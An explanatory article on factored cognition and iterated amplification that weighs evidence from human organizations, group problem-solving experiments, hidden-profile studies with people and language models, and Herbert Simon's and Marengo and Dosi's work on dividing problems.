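# Human division of labor as evidence about factored cognition

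## What factored cognition claims and why organizations are cited

Factored cognition is the proposal that people or AI systems can solve a hard problem by splitting it into many small tasks, each of which a worker can do without knowledge of the rest. The term also refers to the open research question of which kinds of thinking can be divided this way. Ought, a non-profit research organization, made this question its main project in 2018. People have long divided hard work among themselves in firms, bureaucracies, laboratories, crews and software projects, and both supporters and critics of the proposal cite the results.

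Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer. That is enough time to look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but someone who has never studied supersymmetry could not answer a question about it. The person can then hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is just as able and willing and also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back immediately. Every copy can in turn use 100 copies of its own, and so on.

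One layer of helpers supplies about 25 hours of work, two layers about 2,500 hours (more than a working year), and three layers over 100 working years. But the person at the top still has only 15 minutes to write the questions and read the answers, or nine seconds for each of 100 helpers. Everyone in the arrangement is a bounded-context worker, meaning a person or an AI call that sees a limited amount of material and works for a limited time.

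### A small question, divided

Suppose a town wants to know which of two planned bus lines, A or B, would cost less to run. In this imaginary town every bus in service costs 200,000 a year, and line B crosses a toll bridge. Workers could divide the question like this, with the answers in italics:

- Which line costs less to run for a year? *Line B, by 100,000.*
  - What does line A cost? *1,200,000.*
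    - A round trip takes 60 minutes and a bus leaves every 10 minutes. How many buses does the line need? *6.*
    - What is 6 times 200,000? *1,200,000.*
  - What does line B cost? *1,100,000.*
    - A round trip takes 80 minutes and a bus leaves every 20 minutes. How many buses does the line need? *4.*
    - What does a yearly bus permit for the toll bridge cost? *300,000.*
    - What is 4 times 200,000, plus 300,000? *1,100,000.*

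This structure is called a decomposition tree. A question splits into subquestions, which split again, and the answers pass back up. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it correctly without knowing what it is for. The worker who counts six buses, for example, does not need to know that there is a second line or that anyone is worried about money.

The town may end up with a poor plan even if every answer in the tree is correct. Suppose line B could avoid the bridge by a detour that lengthens the round trip to 100 minutes. It would then need five buses and cost 1,000,000, saving another 100,000. The worker who counted buses didn't see the toll, the worker who priced the permit didn't see the timetable, and the worker who added up line B saw both figures but no map. A subquestion about ways around the bridge would reveal the detour, but someone has to think of asking it, and that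 is easiest for a person who can see the timetable, toll and map together. Much of the disagreement about factored cognition is about how often hard problems have options like this detour, and whether workers who see very little can learn to ask about them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, described an idealized version of the tree and called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of a machine, which gives exactly the answer that the same human would give with the help of the same machine. In effect, the human consults a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Factored cognition adds a limit on how long each copy works, which the definition of HCH does not include. The limit makes the question hard, because a copy with ten free years could simply study the whole problem.

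### Why AI safety researchers care

People who train an AI system have to tell good work from bad, but some work is too large for a person to judge. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave the example of an infrastructure bill drafted by an AI. He would find it very hard to say which of two drafts was better, and he hoped that AI help would eventually allow a better decision than even a thousand human readers could reach. In factored cognition, the work would consist of steps that are each small enough for a person to check, so people might supervise all of it even if none of them understood the whole. A 2022 tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems whose reasoning steps people supervise directly with systems that people supervise only by their final results.

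Nobody can employ a million people for each question, let alone an endless tree of them. Iterated amplification is a training method meant to achieve the effect of the tree without building it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure. A human H receives a question and writes a subquestion, which the current model X answers. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds gives a final answer. X is then trained to give that final answer directly. At first X produces noise, so H can answer only the questions that need no help, and X learns those. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those too.

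The training happens in stages. X₁ imitates H alone, X₂ imitates H with X₁ as a helper, and X₃ imitates H with X₂ as a helper. If the imitation is good, Xₙ stands in for a tree n levels deep, although nobody ever ran more than one level of splitting at a time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest form as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model, and notes that many of its proposals build on the same framework. A good part of AI safety planning has therefore relied on the assumption that the splitting works.

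The trained model does not have to break a problem into a tree of subproblems. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But it somewhat weakens the case that people can supervise the model, because the small steps they can check are in the training data, and the trained model may reach its answers in a very different way.

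Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the same shuffle. This task is simple to split, since applying the shuffle 20 times is the same as applying it 10 times and then 10 times more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. These results support the training method, but a hand-written program did the human's part, so the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", as Christiano and colleagues wrote.

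Ought tried it with people. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes seven one-hour online sessions over two months, each with seven to ten participants, for about 50 hours of participants' time in total. In all but one of them the participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Ought called these sessions exploratory: they served to improve its methods and build intuition, and it did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. (The same goes for its relay experiment, in which programmers handed on a problem every ten minutes.)

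Because direct evidence is thin, both sides have cited organizations. Supporters note that economies produce things no individual understands, and Christiano and colleagues cite the success of human organizations in support of their key assumption. Opponents counter that companies seem to divide thinking badly, as John Wentworth argued in a dispute with Rohin Shah and Wei Dai.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

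Both appeals can be correct, because they bear on different claims:

1. A group can do what no member could do alone.
2. A group can do this although no member understands the whole.
3. A group can do this although every member works on the problem for only minutes.

Few people dispute that a group can do what none of its members could do alone. A team of lawyers can review more documents before a trial than one lawyer could, even if the senior partner understands the whole case and the others only add hours of work. Iterated amplification needs only a small gain from working together. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten agents together do even 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from. But the group must do better than a single agent again in every round, when each agent has already learned what the previous round taught.

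Economies do support the claim that no member needs to understand the whole, but a person who doesn't understand the whole can still know a part very deeply. An engineer who could not explain an aircraft's engines may have spent twenty years on its wings, sat through hundreds of meetings with the engine team, and learned whom to call when a figure looks odd. Each helper in Ought's thought experiment works for only 15 minutes. The helpers are also copies who know the same things, whereas organizations gain a lot from members who know different things, a difference that people who cite economies tend to overlook. If the person at the top of the tree of helpers has never studied supersymmetry, neither has anyone else in it. A firm would hire a physicist, but the tree would have to work out the physics from textbooks in 15-minute slices, and no helper would work long enough to become a physicist.

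Factored cognition needs the claim about minutes. The limit applies only to what workers learn about the problem at hand, so they can bring language, arithmetic and general knowledge with them. A clerk who adds a column of figures for a stranger is therefore a fair example, despite ten years of school, but the wing engineer is not. If people who each spent minutes solved a problem that nobody could grasp in minutes, that would support all three claims. An aircraft maker's success supports at most the other two. A single success also doesn't show how many other problems could be divided.

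Failed projects also need careful interpretation. Christiano and colleagues list some reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than human coworkers. The copies can work one after another, where a human team often has to work in parallel, and training gives them no aim except the task, so there are no office politics to manage. (Training may not achieve this.) A project that failed because of rivalry or a deadline is therefore weak evidence against factored cognition. A failure is much stronger evidence if it happened because nobody noticed how two parts affected each other, since the workers in a tree see even less of each other's parts.

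### Four questions for any human case

Four questions help place a case among these claims: did anyone understand the whole task, how much did each worker know, who divided the work, and how did anyone check the result?

If someone kept the whole project in mind, the case may show only that one mind can use a lot of help. Many projects have an integrator, a person or group that fits the pieces together and is responsible for the result. An integrator who reads everything and redoes the weak parts is doing work that a factored cognition tree would have to do without. An integrator who compares a few totals, like the person at the top of the bus question, is much closer to what factored cognition requires.

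Finding out what each worker knew is harder than it sounds. The written instructions for a job may look self-contained even when the people who follow them rely on years of shared practice or on asking colleagues. Time spent on the job, material seen and conversations with others all count as context, and a case in which workers had plenty of all three is weak evidence about workers who have none.

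Deciding how to split a problem takes thought, and is often the hardest part of solving it. If an expert spends a year designing a scheme and a hundred clerks then carry it out in small steps, this shows that people can factor the execution but leaves open whether they can factor the design. In HCH, the same human who answers the questions also has to do all of the splitting. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the splitting rules came from outside. The same is true of many human successes, and it is easy to miss because the expert has usually left by the time the clerks start work.

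Many groups find their mistakes when the program crashes or customers complain. These groups can get by with a rather poor division of labour because they can keep repairing the result until it works. Iterated amplification is for tasks where no such test exists or where it comes too late, which is why checking matters. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where each new data point about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. Someone has to trust the answer before then, based on the subanswers and whatever checks other workers could make with as little context as the people who wrote those subanswers.

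## Deciding whether a group will beat one person

Dividing a problem takes effort, so it helps to know beforehand whether several people will do better than one. Psychologists have tested this for about a century, mostly by giving small groups a puzzle or a decision and timing or scoring the result. Whether the groups do better depends a good deal on what they are compared with.

### What separate people would achieve

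In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students who worked alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%) and the individuals 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw attributed the groups' success to discussion among their members, and social scientists often cited her result as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals.

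Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a duller explanation. A group of four has four chances of including someone who could have solved the puzzle alone. If each person succeeds with probability p, a group of n people includes at least one solver with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Four people who each succeed 20% of the time will all fail 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the group succeeds 59% of the time even if nobody learns anything from anyone else. A fair test therefore compares a group with the best of the same number of people working separately, which psychologists call a nominal group. For Shaw's puzzles the comparison looks like this:

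| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Predicted for groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi (moving stacked discs) | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The formula accounts for most of the groups' lead on the husbands and tower puzzles, and with only five groups the rest could easily be chance. It doesn't fit the results on the missionaries puzzle. A true individual success rate of 20% would explain the groups' results, but at that rate the chance that all 21 individuals would fail is less than 1%.

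Lorge and Solomon's second model is closer to factored cognition. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group of four succeeds if it has someone for each stage, even if no member can do both. Nobody can do the first stage in 24% of groups (0.7⁴), and the same is true of the second. These cases overlap in the 9% of groups where nobody can do either stage (0.55⁴), so the probability of success is 1 − 0.24 − 0.24 + 0.09, or 61%. It would be 48% if the group needed one person who could do both stages. Shaw's groups solved the husbands puzzle 60% of the time. But Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to come out near that figure, so the match shows only that pooled partial abilities could explain her data.

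The gain is much larger with more stages. By Lorge and Solomon's formula, if a task has ten independent, equally hard stages and one person completes the whole task 5% of the time, a group of four completes it about 95% of the time. This is about the strongest theoretical case for dividing a problem, but the formula assumes that the group adopts the right answer at every stage as soon as any member has it. If the group can't tell which member is right and picks one member's answer at random at each stage, it completes the task 5% of the time, the same as one person.

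### Process loss

Groups often fall short of what their members could achieve together. The psychologist Ivan Steiner, who wrote about group productivity in the 1960s and 1970s, called this shortfall process loss. Members may quarrel, agree too early on a wrong answer, or make less effort because others are working too.

What the members could achieve depends on how the task combines their contributions, and Steiner distinguished several types:

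- In an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the efforts add up.
- In a disjunctive task, one successful member is enough. Shaw's puzzles are of this type, and so the formula applies to them.
- In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member sets the limit, as with climbers on one rope.
- In a discretionary task, the group decides how much weight to give each member, for example when it estimates a price.

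A decomposition tree contains more than one type of task. If several workers try the same subquestion, the task is disjunctive, provided someone can recognise the right answer. But a question that needs all of its subanswers is conjunctive. If the person at the top of Ought's thought experiment needs 100 answers, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 are right. Adding workers helps with disjunctive tasks and hurts with conjunctive ones, unless somebody catches the errors.

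### Problems where mistakes show

Groups sometimes beat even their best member. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, had people work out a code in which ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, saw its answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. They also proposed more complex sums, which can reveal more in one trial. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Pairs, according to Scientific American, only matched two people working separately. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on cryptarithmetic,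 a related puzzle in which letters replace digits.

In these problems, a member can prove a colleague wrong. Suppose the solvers try A + B and the answer is DG. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so D must be 1. If someone suggests that D is 2, another member can refute this in one sentence, regardless of anyone's confidence or rank. Such a group loses few of its right answers and drops wrong ideas that a person working alone might pursue for several trials.

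A much broader experiment suggests that this property matters more than any other. In *The Task Space*, a study published in *Management Science*, 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best of an equal number of people working alone in only 26%. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer to the task was correct. Groups did very well at unscrambling words and badly at a moral dilemma. They also beat the best individual at constructing words from letters, where anyone can see whether a word is valid, but not at writing advertisements, where they got caught up in discussing whether an advertisement was appealing.

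Tasks with clearly separable parts also favoured groups, though this mattered much less for the predictions. On such tasks, a group can beat the best individual and still waste labour. When asked to find ways to categorise foods, groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately, each as productive as the best individual, would produce up to three times as many once their lists were combined. When outputs can simply be added together, the combined output of separate workers is a better baseline than the output of the best single worker.

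These results are awkward for factored cognition because its supporters want to use it for questions whose final answers are hard to check. The experiments give reason to expect good results from steps that are easy to check, like the sums in the bus example. They give much less reason to expect good results from the choice of which steps to take, which is where the detour was lost.

### Harder versions of the same task

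Harder problems might favor groups because they provide more work to share, but they also require more coordination. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, tested how difficulty affects groups' relative performance, using a task whose difficulty they could adjust without changing anything else. Solvers assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and the assignments must follow rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". An easy version has 6 students, 4 rooms and 2 rules, and a hard one has 18 students, 8 rooms and 18 rules.

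First, 1,200 people solved five such problems alone, so that the researchers could measure each person's skill. Later, 828 of them came back to solve five new problems, with ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned 237 to work alone and 591 to work in groups of three, whose members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. They then compared the groups with nominal groups of three. The "best" member of a nominal group was the one who had done best in the first round, as a manager might choose someone on past performance.

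Across all levels of difficulty, the groups' solutions scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher than a random member's and about 0.08 lower than the highest-scoring member's, so picking the best person gave slightly better answers. But the groups finished the hardest problems as quickly as the fastest individuals, and on complex problems they had a higher score per minute than the most efficient individuals, though not on simple ones.

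These figures measure elapsed time, however. Three people who finish in six minutes have used 18 minutes of labour, so an employer who pays by the hour may still prefer one good worker. Elapsed time is arguably the better measure for factored cognition, since AI copies may be cheap while each has little time.

The effect of difficulty doesn't seem to be general. In *The Task Space*, groups again gained on an average individual as room assignment got harder, but they lost ground as Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions, got harder. Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together*, found the opposite pattern with room assignment when the groups talked over video. On easy problems, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On harder ones, groups scored 90% and individuals again 94%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The study is weak evidence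 either way because it had only seven groups at each level of difficulty, apparently counted the three members of a group as separate results in its tests, and compared the groups with average individuals. Lorge and Solomon's formula alone would predict some of the groups' lead on the easy problems.

Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that groups have a collective intelligence factor, a general ability that shows up across many tasks, much as a person who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. Critics have objected that the factor may largely reflect how able the individual members are. A later review of 21 studies, cited in *The Task Space*, found collective intelligence only for well-structured tasks, which have a known procedure for reaching a solution. Even if the factor is real, it is a difference between groups, and a group that does better than all the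 others could still do worse than its own best member.

### When each member knows something different

In nearly all of these experiments, every member saw the whole problem. Shaw's students all knew the rules of the river crossing, and the people who assigned rooms all saw the same students and rules. The results therefore show when people think better together, but provide little evidence about whether they could do so if each saw only a piece of the problem. They support the first claim in the previous section, that a group can do what no member could do alone, but provide almost no evidence about the other two.

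Hidden-profile experiments come closer to a decomposition tree. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong choice, and the right one becomes visible only when members pool facts that each of them holds alone. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four members choose a place of refuge. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both towns are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. But each also knows one more thing:

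- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

None of these facts rules out a town by itself, but together they mean the bridge will flood and the tunnel is probably blocked. The group should therefore go to North Hill, which still has a driveway.

Stasser and Titus introduced this set-up in 1985 and found that discussion often fails to bring out facts that only one member holds. According to Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed that groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what one member knows. These groups also find the right choice less often than groups whose members all have the full information.

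Part of the reason is the same arithmetic that helped Shaw's groups. If each member mentions a given fact with probability 20%, a fact that all four know comes up 59% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 20% of the time. To reach North Hill, the group needs several of these unshared facts to come up. The members also don't know which of their facts are unique, so they have no reason to mention those first.

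Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models, first released in 2025. They gave three of the tasks to human groups as well, which allows a comparison with groups of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Correct choices on three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
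| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion gave the people about half of the improvement that full information would have given them, and the models a little under a third. The models used the facts better than the people did but were worse at eliciting them from one another. The exact shares are unreliable with only three tasks, but discussion clearly gave both kinds of group only part of the possible improvement.

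On all 65 tasks, groups from 15 models chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, against 80.7% for single models that had all the facts. Some of this gap is by design, because Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write most of the tasks and kept those that it could usually solve with all the facts and rarely with only one member's share. The design did not fix how much discussion would help, which varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, reached 67.1%, while one small version of GPT-5 gained nothing from discussion. More capable models were not reliably better at discussion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

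Discussion seemed to help less in larger groups. GPT-4.1 gained 35 percentage points from discussion in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, the decline was uneven, and most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

Changing how a group holds its discussion can make it more accurate. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 were right only 3.7% of the time after free discussion. This rose to 92.6% when Li and colleagues added everything each member knew to its first message, and to 80% when each member instead had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Babu and colleagues used a controller that decides after each message who should speak next and whether to ask for evidence or challenge the current favourite. They report that this sometimes did better than giving every member all the facts from the start.

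Forced disclosure works in these tasks because there are few facts. The refuge example has eleven, which every member can read in a minute. In a problem large enough to need a tree, nobody has time to read everything, so each worker must leave most of what they know out of the answer they send up the tree. The members of a hidden-profile group also know what the decision is and can question one another, whereas a worker with a self-contained subtask may not even know that anyone plans to cross the bridge. As with the bus detour, someone further up would have to think to ask about the river and the dam together.

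## Choosing where to split a problem

Anyone who divides a problem must decide which considerations to keep together, like the river and the dam in the refuge example, and which can safely go to different people. Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations solve problems, gave the best-known answer, which is to split the problem where its parts affect each other least.

### Rooms and cubicles

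In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, so heat passes quickly between cubicles in the same room and slowly from room to room.

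A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. A1 shares a thick wall with B1, and A2 with B2. This matrix shows how readily heat flows between each pair:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | – | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 100 | – | 0 | 1 |
| B1 | 1 | 0 | – | 100 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. Suppose 100 means that a cubicle one degree colder than its neighbour warms at a rate of one degree per hour, and 1 means a hundredth of that rate. The temperatures then change like this:

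| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 30 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| After three hours | 24.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| After ten days | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Someone predicting room A's temperature for the first three hours could ignore room B and be wrong by only 0.3 degrees. Over ten days room B matters a lot, but only through its average temperature. If B1 and B2 had started at 29 and 1 degrees instead of 16 and 14, room A would have ended up the same. Simon notes that one thermometer per room is enough once the cubicles in each room have evened out.

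Simon thinks the boundaries between departments work much like the walls between rooms, since most people in an organization deal mainly with a few colleagues. A decomposition tree relies on the same property. Each worker ignores the other branches, as one can ignore room B for a few hours, and passes up a short answer, like a single thermometer reading. In the bus example, the person at the top needs only a total for each line, because how line A runs doesn't affect the cost of line B. But the tree also separated line B's bus count from its toll, and both depend on the route. It would have been better to ask one worker for the cheapest way to run line B.

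Some parts of a problem are hard to separate because they are strongly linked to nearly all the others. Simon found that most prices in an economy depend mainly on a few others, but that household consumption is tied to most industries. A budget that all parts of a project share may cause the same difficulty.

Simon also noticed that people lose certain facts when they arrange what they know as an outline. Someone who draws a face usually starts with its shape, adds the eyes, nose and mouth, and then fills in pupils and lashes. The outline can include how the eyes relate to the mouth, but not how a detail of one relates to a detail of the other. Simon thought that untrained people's drawings typically lose such relations. A decomposition tree is an outline of this kind, and the detour was a relation between details on different branches.

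### Two watchmakers

Simon's most famous argument for building things out of stable parts is a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning. Tempus adds one part after another, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer. Hora joins ten parts into a stable piece, ten such pieces into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the piece he is assembling.

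Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part. Simon estimates that Tempus then needs about 4,000 times as long for a watch. He combines three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small, 10 larger and 1 final), and Tempus only one.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus completes about 44 in a million attempts and Hora nine in ten, a ratio of about 20,000.

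This gives 20 × 20,000 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounds up. But he used the work lost per interruption instead of the work done per attempt. Most of Hora's attempts succeed and take the full ten steps, so the average attempt takes about 9.6 steps, not 5. The factor of 20 should therefore be about 10, which halves the result.

An exact formula confirms this. If an interruption has probability p at each step, the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of n parts is

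((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of 111 assemblies, or about 1,170 in total, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. That is still an enormous difference, but it depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of interruption per step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |
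| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

Joining the subassemblies takes Hora 110 extra steps even without interruptions, so Tempus is faster when interruptions come less often than about once every 5,000 steps.

A bounded-context worker is like a watchmaker who is certain to be interrupted. Workers who each had to stop after 50 steps could never finish a watch of Tempus's design, however many of them there were, but they could easily finish one of Hora's. This is a good argument for factored cognition wherever a design like Hora's is available. However, Simon's story begins after Hora has found a way to make ten parts hold together on their own. Simon doesn't say how long that took, or whether every watch allows it.

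### A safe whose dials click

Simon says that in problem solving, a partial result that people can recognise as progress plays the role of Hora's stable pieces. He illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly would need to try half of them on average, or 50 billion billion. At one try per second, this would take over a trillion years. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set one dial at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the safe after about 500 tries, in just over eight minutes.

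Suppose ten burglars take one dial each on a safe. If the dials don't click, this is useless, because nobody can tell whether their own dial is right. The burglars would do better to divide up the list of combinations, but that makes them only ten times faster. Splitting the work by dial helps when the dials click, because each burglar then gets feedback on their own part.

In an intermediate case, the safe clicks only when both dials of a pair are right, so each pair takes about 5,000 tries and all five pairs take about 25,000. If it clicks only when a group of five dials is right, the two groups together take about 10 billion tries. The number of tries depends mostly on how many dials the burglar has to get right before hearing a click. Simon thought the safe might exaggerate how much splitting helps, because all its combinations are equally likely. People who work on real problems usually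 have some idea of where to look.

In a decomposition tree, some subanswers can be checked without knowing the rest of the tree. For example, anyone can check a count of six buses by redoing the division. The choice of subquestions can't be checked this way.

### Are most hard problems nearly decomposable?

Simon argues that complex things form much faster from stable parts, so most complex things are made of such parts. *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) applies this to multicelled organisms, arguing that nearly decomposable ones gain fitness faster under natural selection. These are good reasons to expect near-decomposability in living things, and perhaps in firms that grew by combining smaller ones.

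We have only weak reasons to expect an arbitrary problem to be nearly decomposable, because nobody had to assemble it from stable parts before asking it. Simon himself says that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, and that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. If he is right, the problems that people have solved by dividing them are a biased sample. Firms choose products they know how to divide, and problems that resist division remain unsolved or are never clearly formulated. A long list of successful human projects therefore shows that many problems are divisible, but not what share of hard problems are.

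A problem can be hard to divide even if the system it concerns is nearly decomposable. Ignoring a weak interaction causes only a small error when we predict temperatures, but when we look for the best of many plans, a weak interaction can determine which of two completely different plans is best.

### Parts that have to change together

The economists Marengo and Dosi modeled this difficulty in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (2005). A problem has N parts, each in state 0 or 1, and some combinations of states are better than others. A split assigns groups of parts, called blocks, to different workers or firms. Each worker tries changes within one block while everything else stays the same, and keeps a change if the whole does at least as well. The search gets stuck when no worker can improve the whole alone.

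Two parts are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Second part is 0 | Second part is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First part is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First part is 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two workers each control one part and start at 00. If either changes their part, the payoff falls from 1 to 0, so neither makes a change and they never reach 11. One worker who controlled both parts would find 11 at once. Both workers are honest, competent and care about the whole, so better incentives wouldn't help. Checking each worker's decision separately wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each is right that changing their own part makes things worse.

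The bus detour has the same structure. Line B costs 1,100,000 with four buses crossing the bridge. Adding a fifth bus on that route raises the cost to 1,300,000. Taking the detour with only four buses breaks the timetable, since a bus would come every 25 minutes instead of every 20. The cost falls to 1,000,000 only with both changes.

Whether a split works can depend on which parts it groups together. In one of Marengo and Dosi's examples with three parts, the best combination is 100 and the second best is 010. Workers who control one part each can get stuck at 010 from every starting point except 100 itself. If one worker controls the first two parts and another controls the third, they can reach 100 from anywhere. But if one worker controls the first and third parts, or the second and third, they can't leave 010, because getting from there to 100 requires changing the first two parts together.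 All three two-worker splits have one block of two parts and one of a single part, so the number and size of the blocks don't determine whether a split is good.

For some problems, no split is sure to work. If the best and second-best combinations differ in every part, only someone who changes all the parts at once can get from the second best to the best. Marengo and Dosi also tested random problems with 12 parts, in which each part's contribution depended on a few others. Even with very few such links, reaching the best combination from every starting point usually required keeping all or nearly all 12 parts in one block.

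### A good answer soon or the best one later

But people who divide a problem may accept a good answer instead of the best one. In Marengo and Dosi's random problems, smaller blocks were enough if any of the best few per cent of combinations would do. Each time the largest block shrinks by one part, the expected search time halves. Giving up the best answer for a faster search is especially worthwhile if strong interactions stay inside the blocks and only weak ones cross between them, which is the case Simon had in mind.

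Marengo and Dosi compared two searches on a 12-part problem that had no perfect split. One split the problem fully and changed a single part at a time, while the other left it whole and could change any number of parts together. The one-part search was ahead for the first 180 tries, but it soon got stuck and was still at the same combination after 3,000 tries. By then the unsplit search was slowly approaching the best combination. The problem had only 4,096 combinations, so searching it whole was feasible. With 100 parts there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and the only practical choice would be between imperfect splits.

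A firm's survival is only weak evidence that it divides its work in the best way. A firm that divides its work too finely may beat its competitors by finding a decent solution first, and the competitors may be gone before their slower search finds a better one. Marengo and Dosi simulated 100 organizations with random splits and regularly replaced the ten worst. Competition removed many of the splits, but the population never converged on a single one. Half of the replacements had new random splits, however, which would have kept some variety in any case.

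Fine splits are much less attractive if the problem keeps changing. When Marengo and Dosi changed the payoffs often enough, organizations that didn't split the problem at all came to dominate, even on problems with perfectly separable parts. A change can leave every organization with a very bad combination, and one that can change many parts at once is more likely to find a large improvement from there. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007), in *The value and costs of modularity*, likewise found that splitting too finely is an advantage in complex but stable settings, but that modular search is inefficient in the long run when conditions are volatile.

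### Finding the split

Marengo and Dosi's method for finding the smallest workable blocks starts from a ranking of every combination, so anyone who could use it would already know the answer. They conclude that finding the best split is harder than solving the problem. This is a serious obstacle for a tree whose workers must choose the split before they know the answer.

But the workers don't need the best split, and they may have seen similar problems. Simon counts previous experience as one of the two main sources of guidance in problem solving, alongside feedback on what one has just tried. A town that has planned fifty bus lines has probably learned to consider the route and the number of buses together. Experience helps much less with a new kind of problem. Marengo and Dosi suggest that new technologies often develop inside integrated firms because someone has to manage the strong interactions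 between the parts. Once a basic design has settled, several firms can divide the work. (The old split can then get in the way of a better design.)

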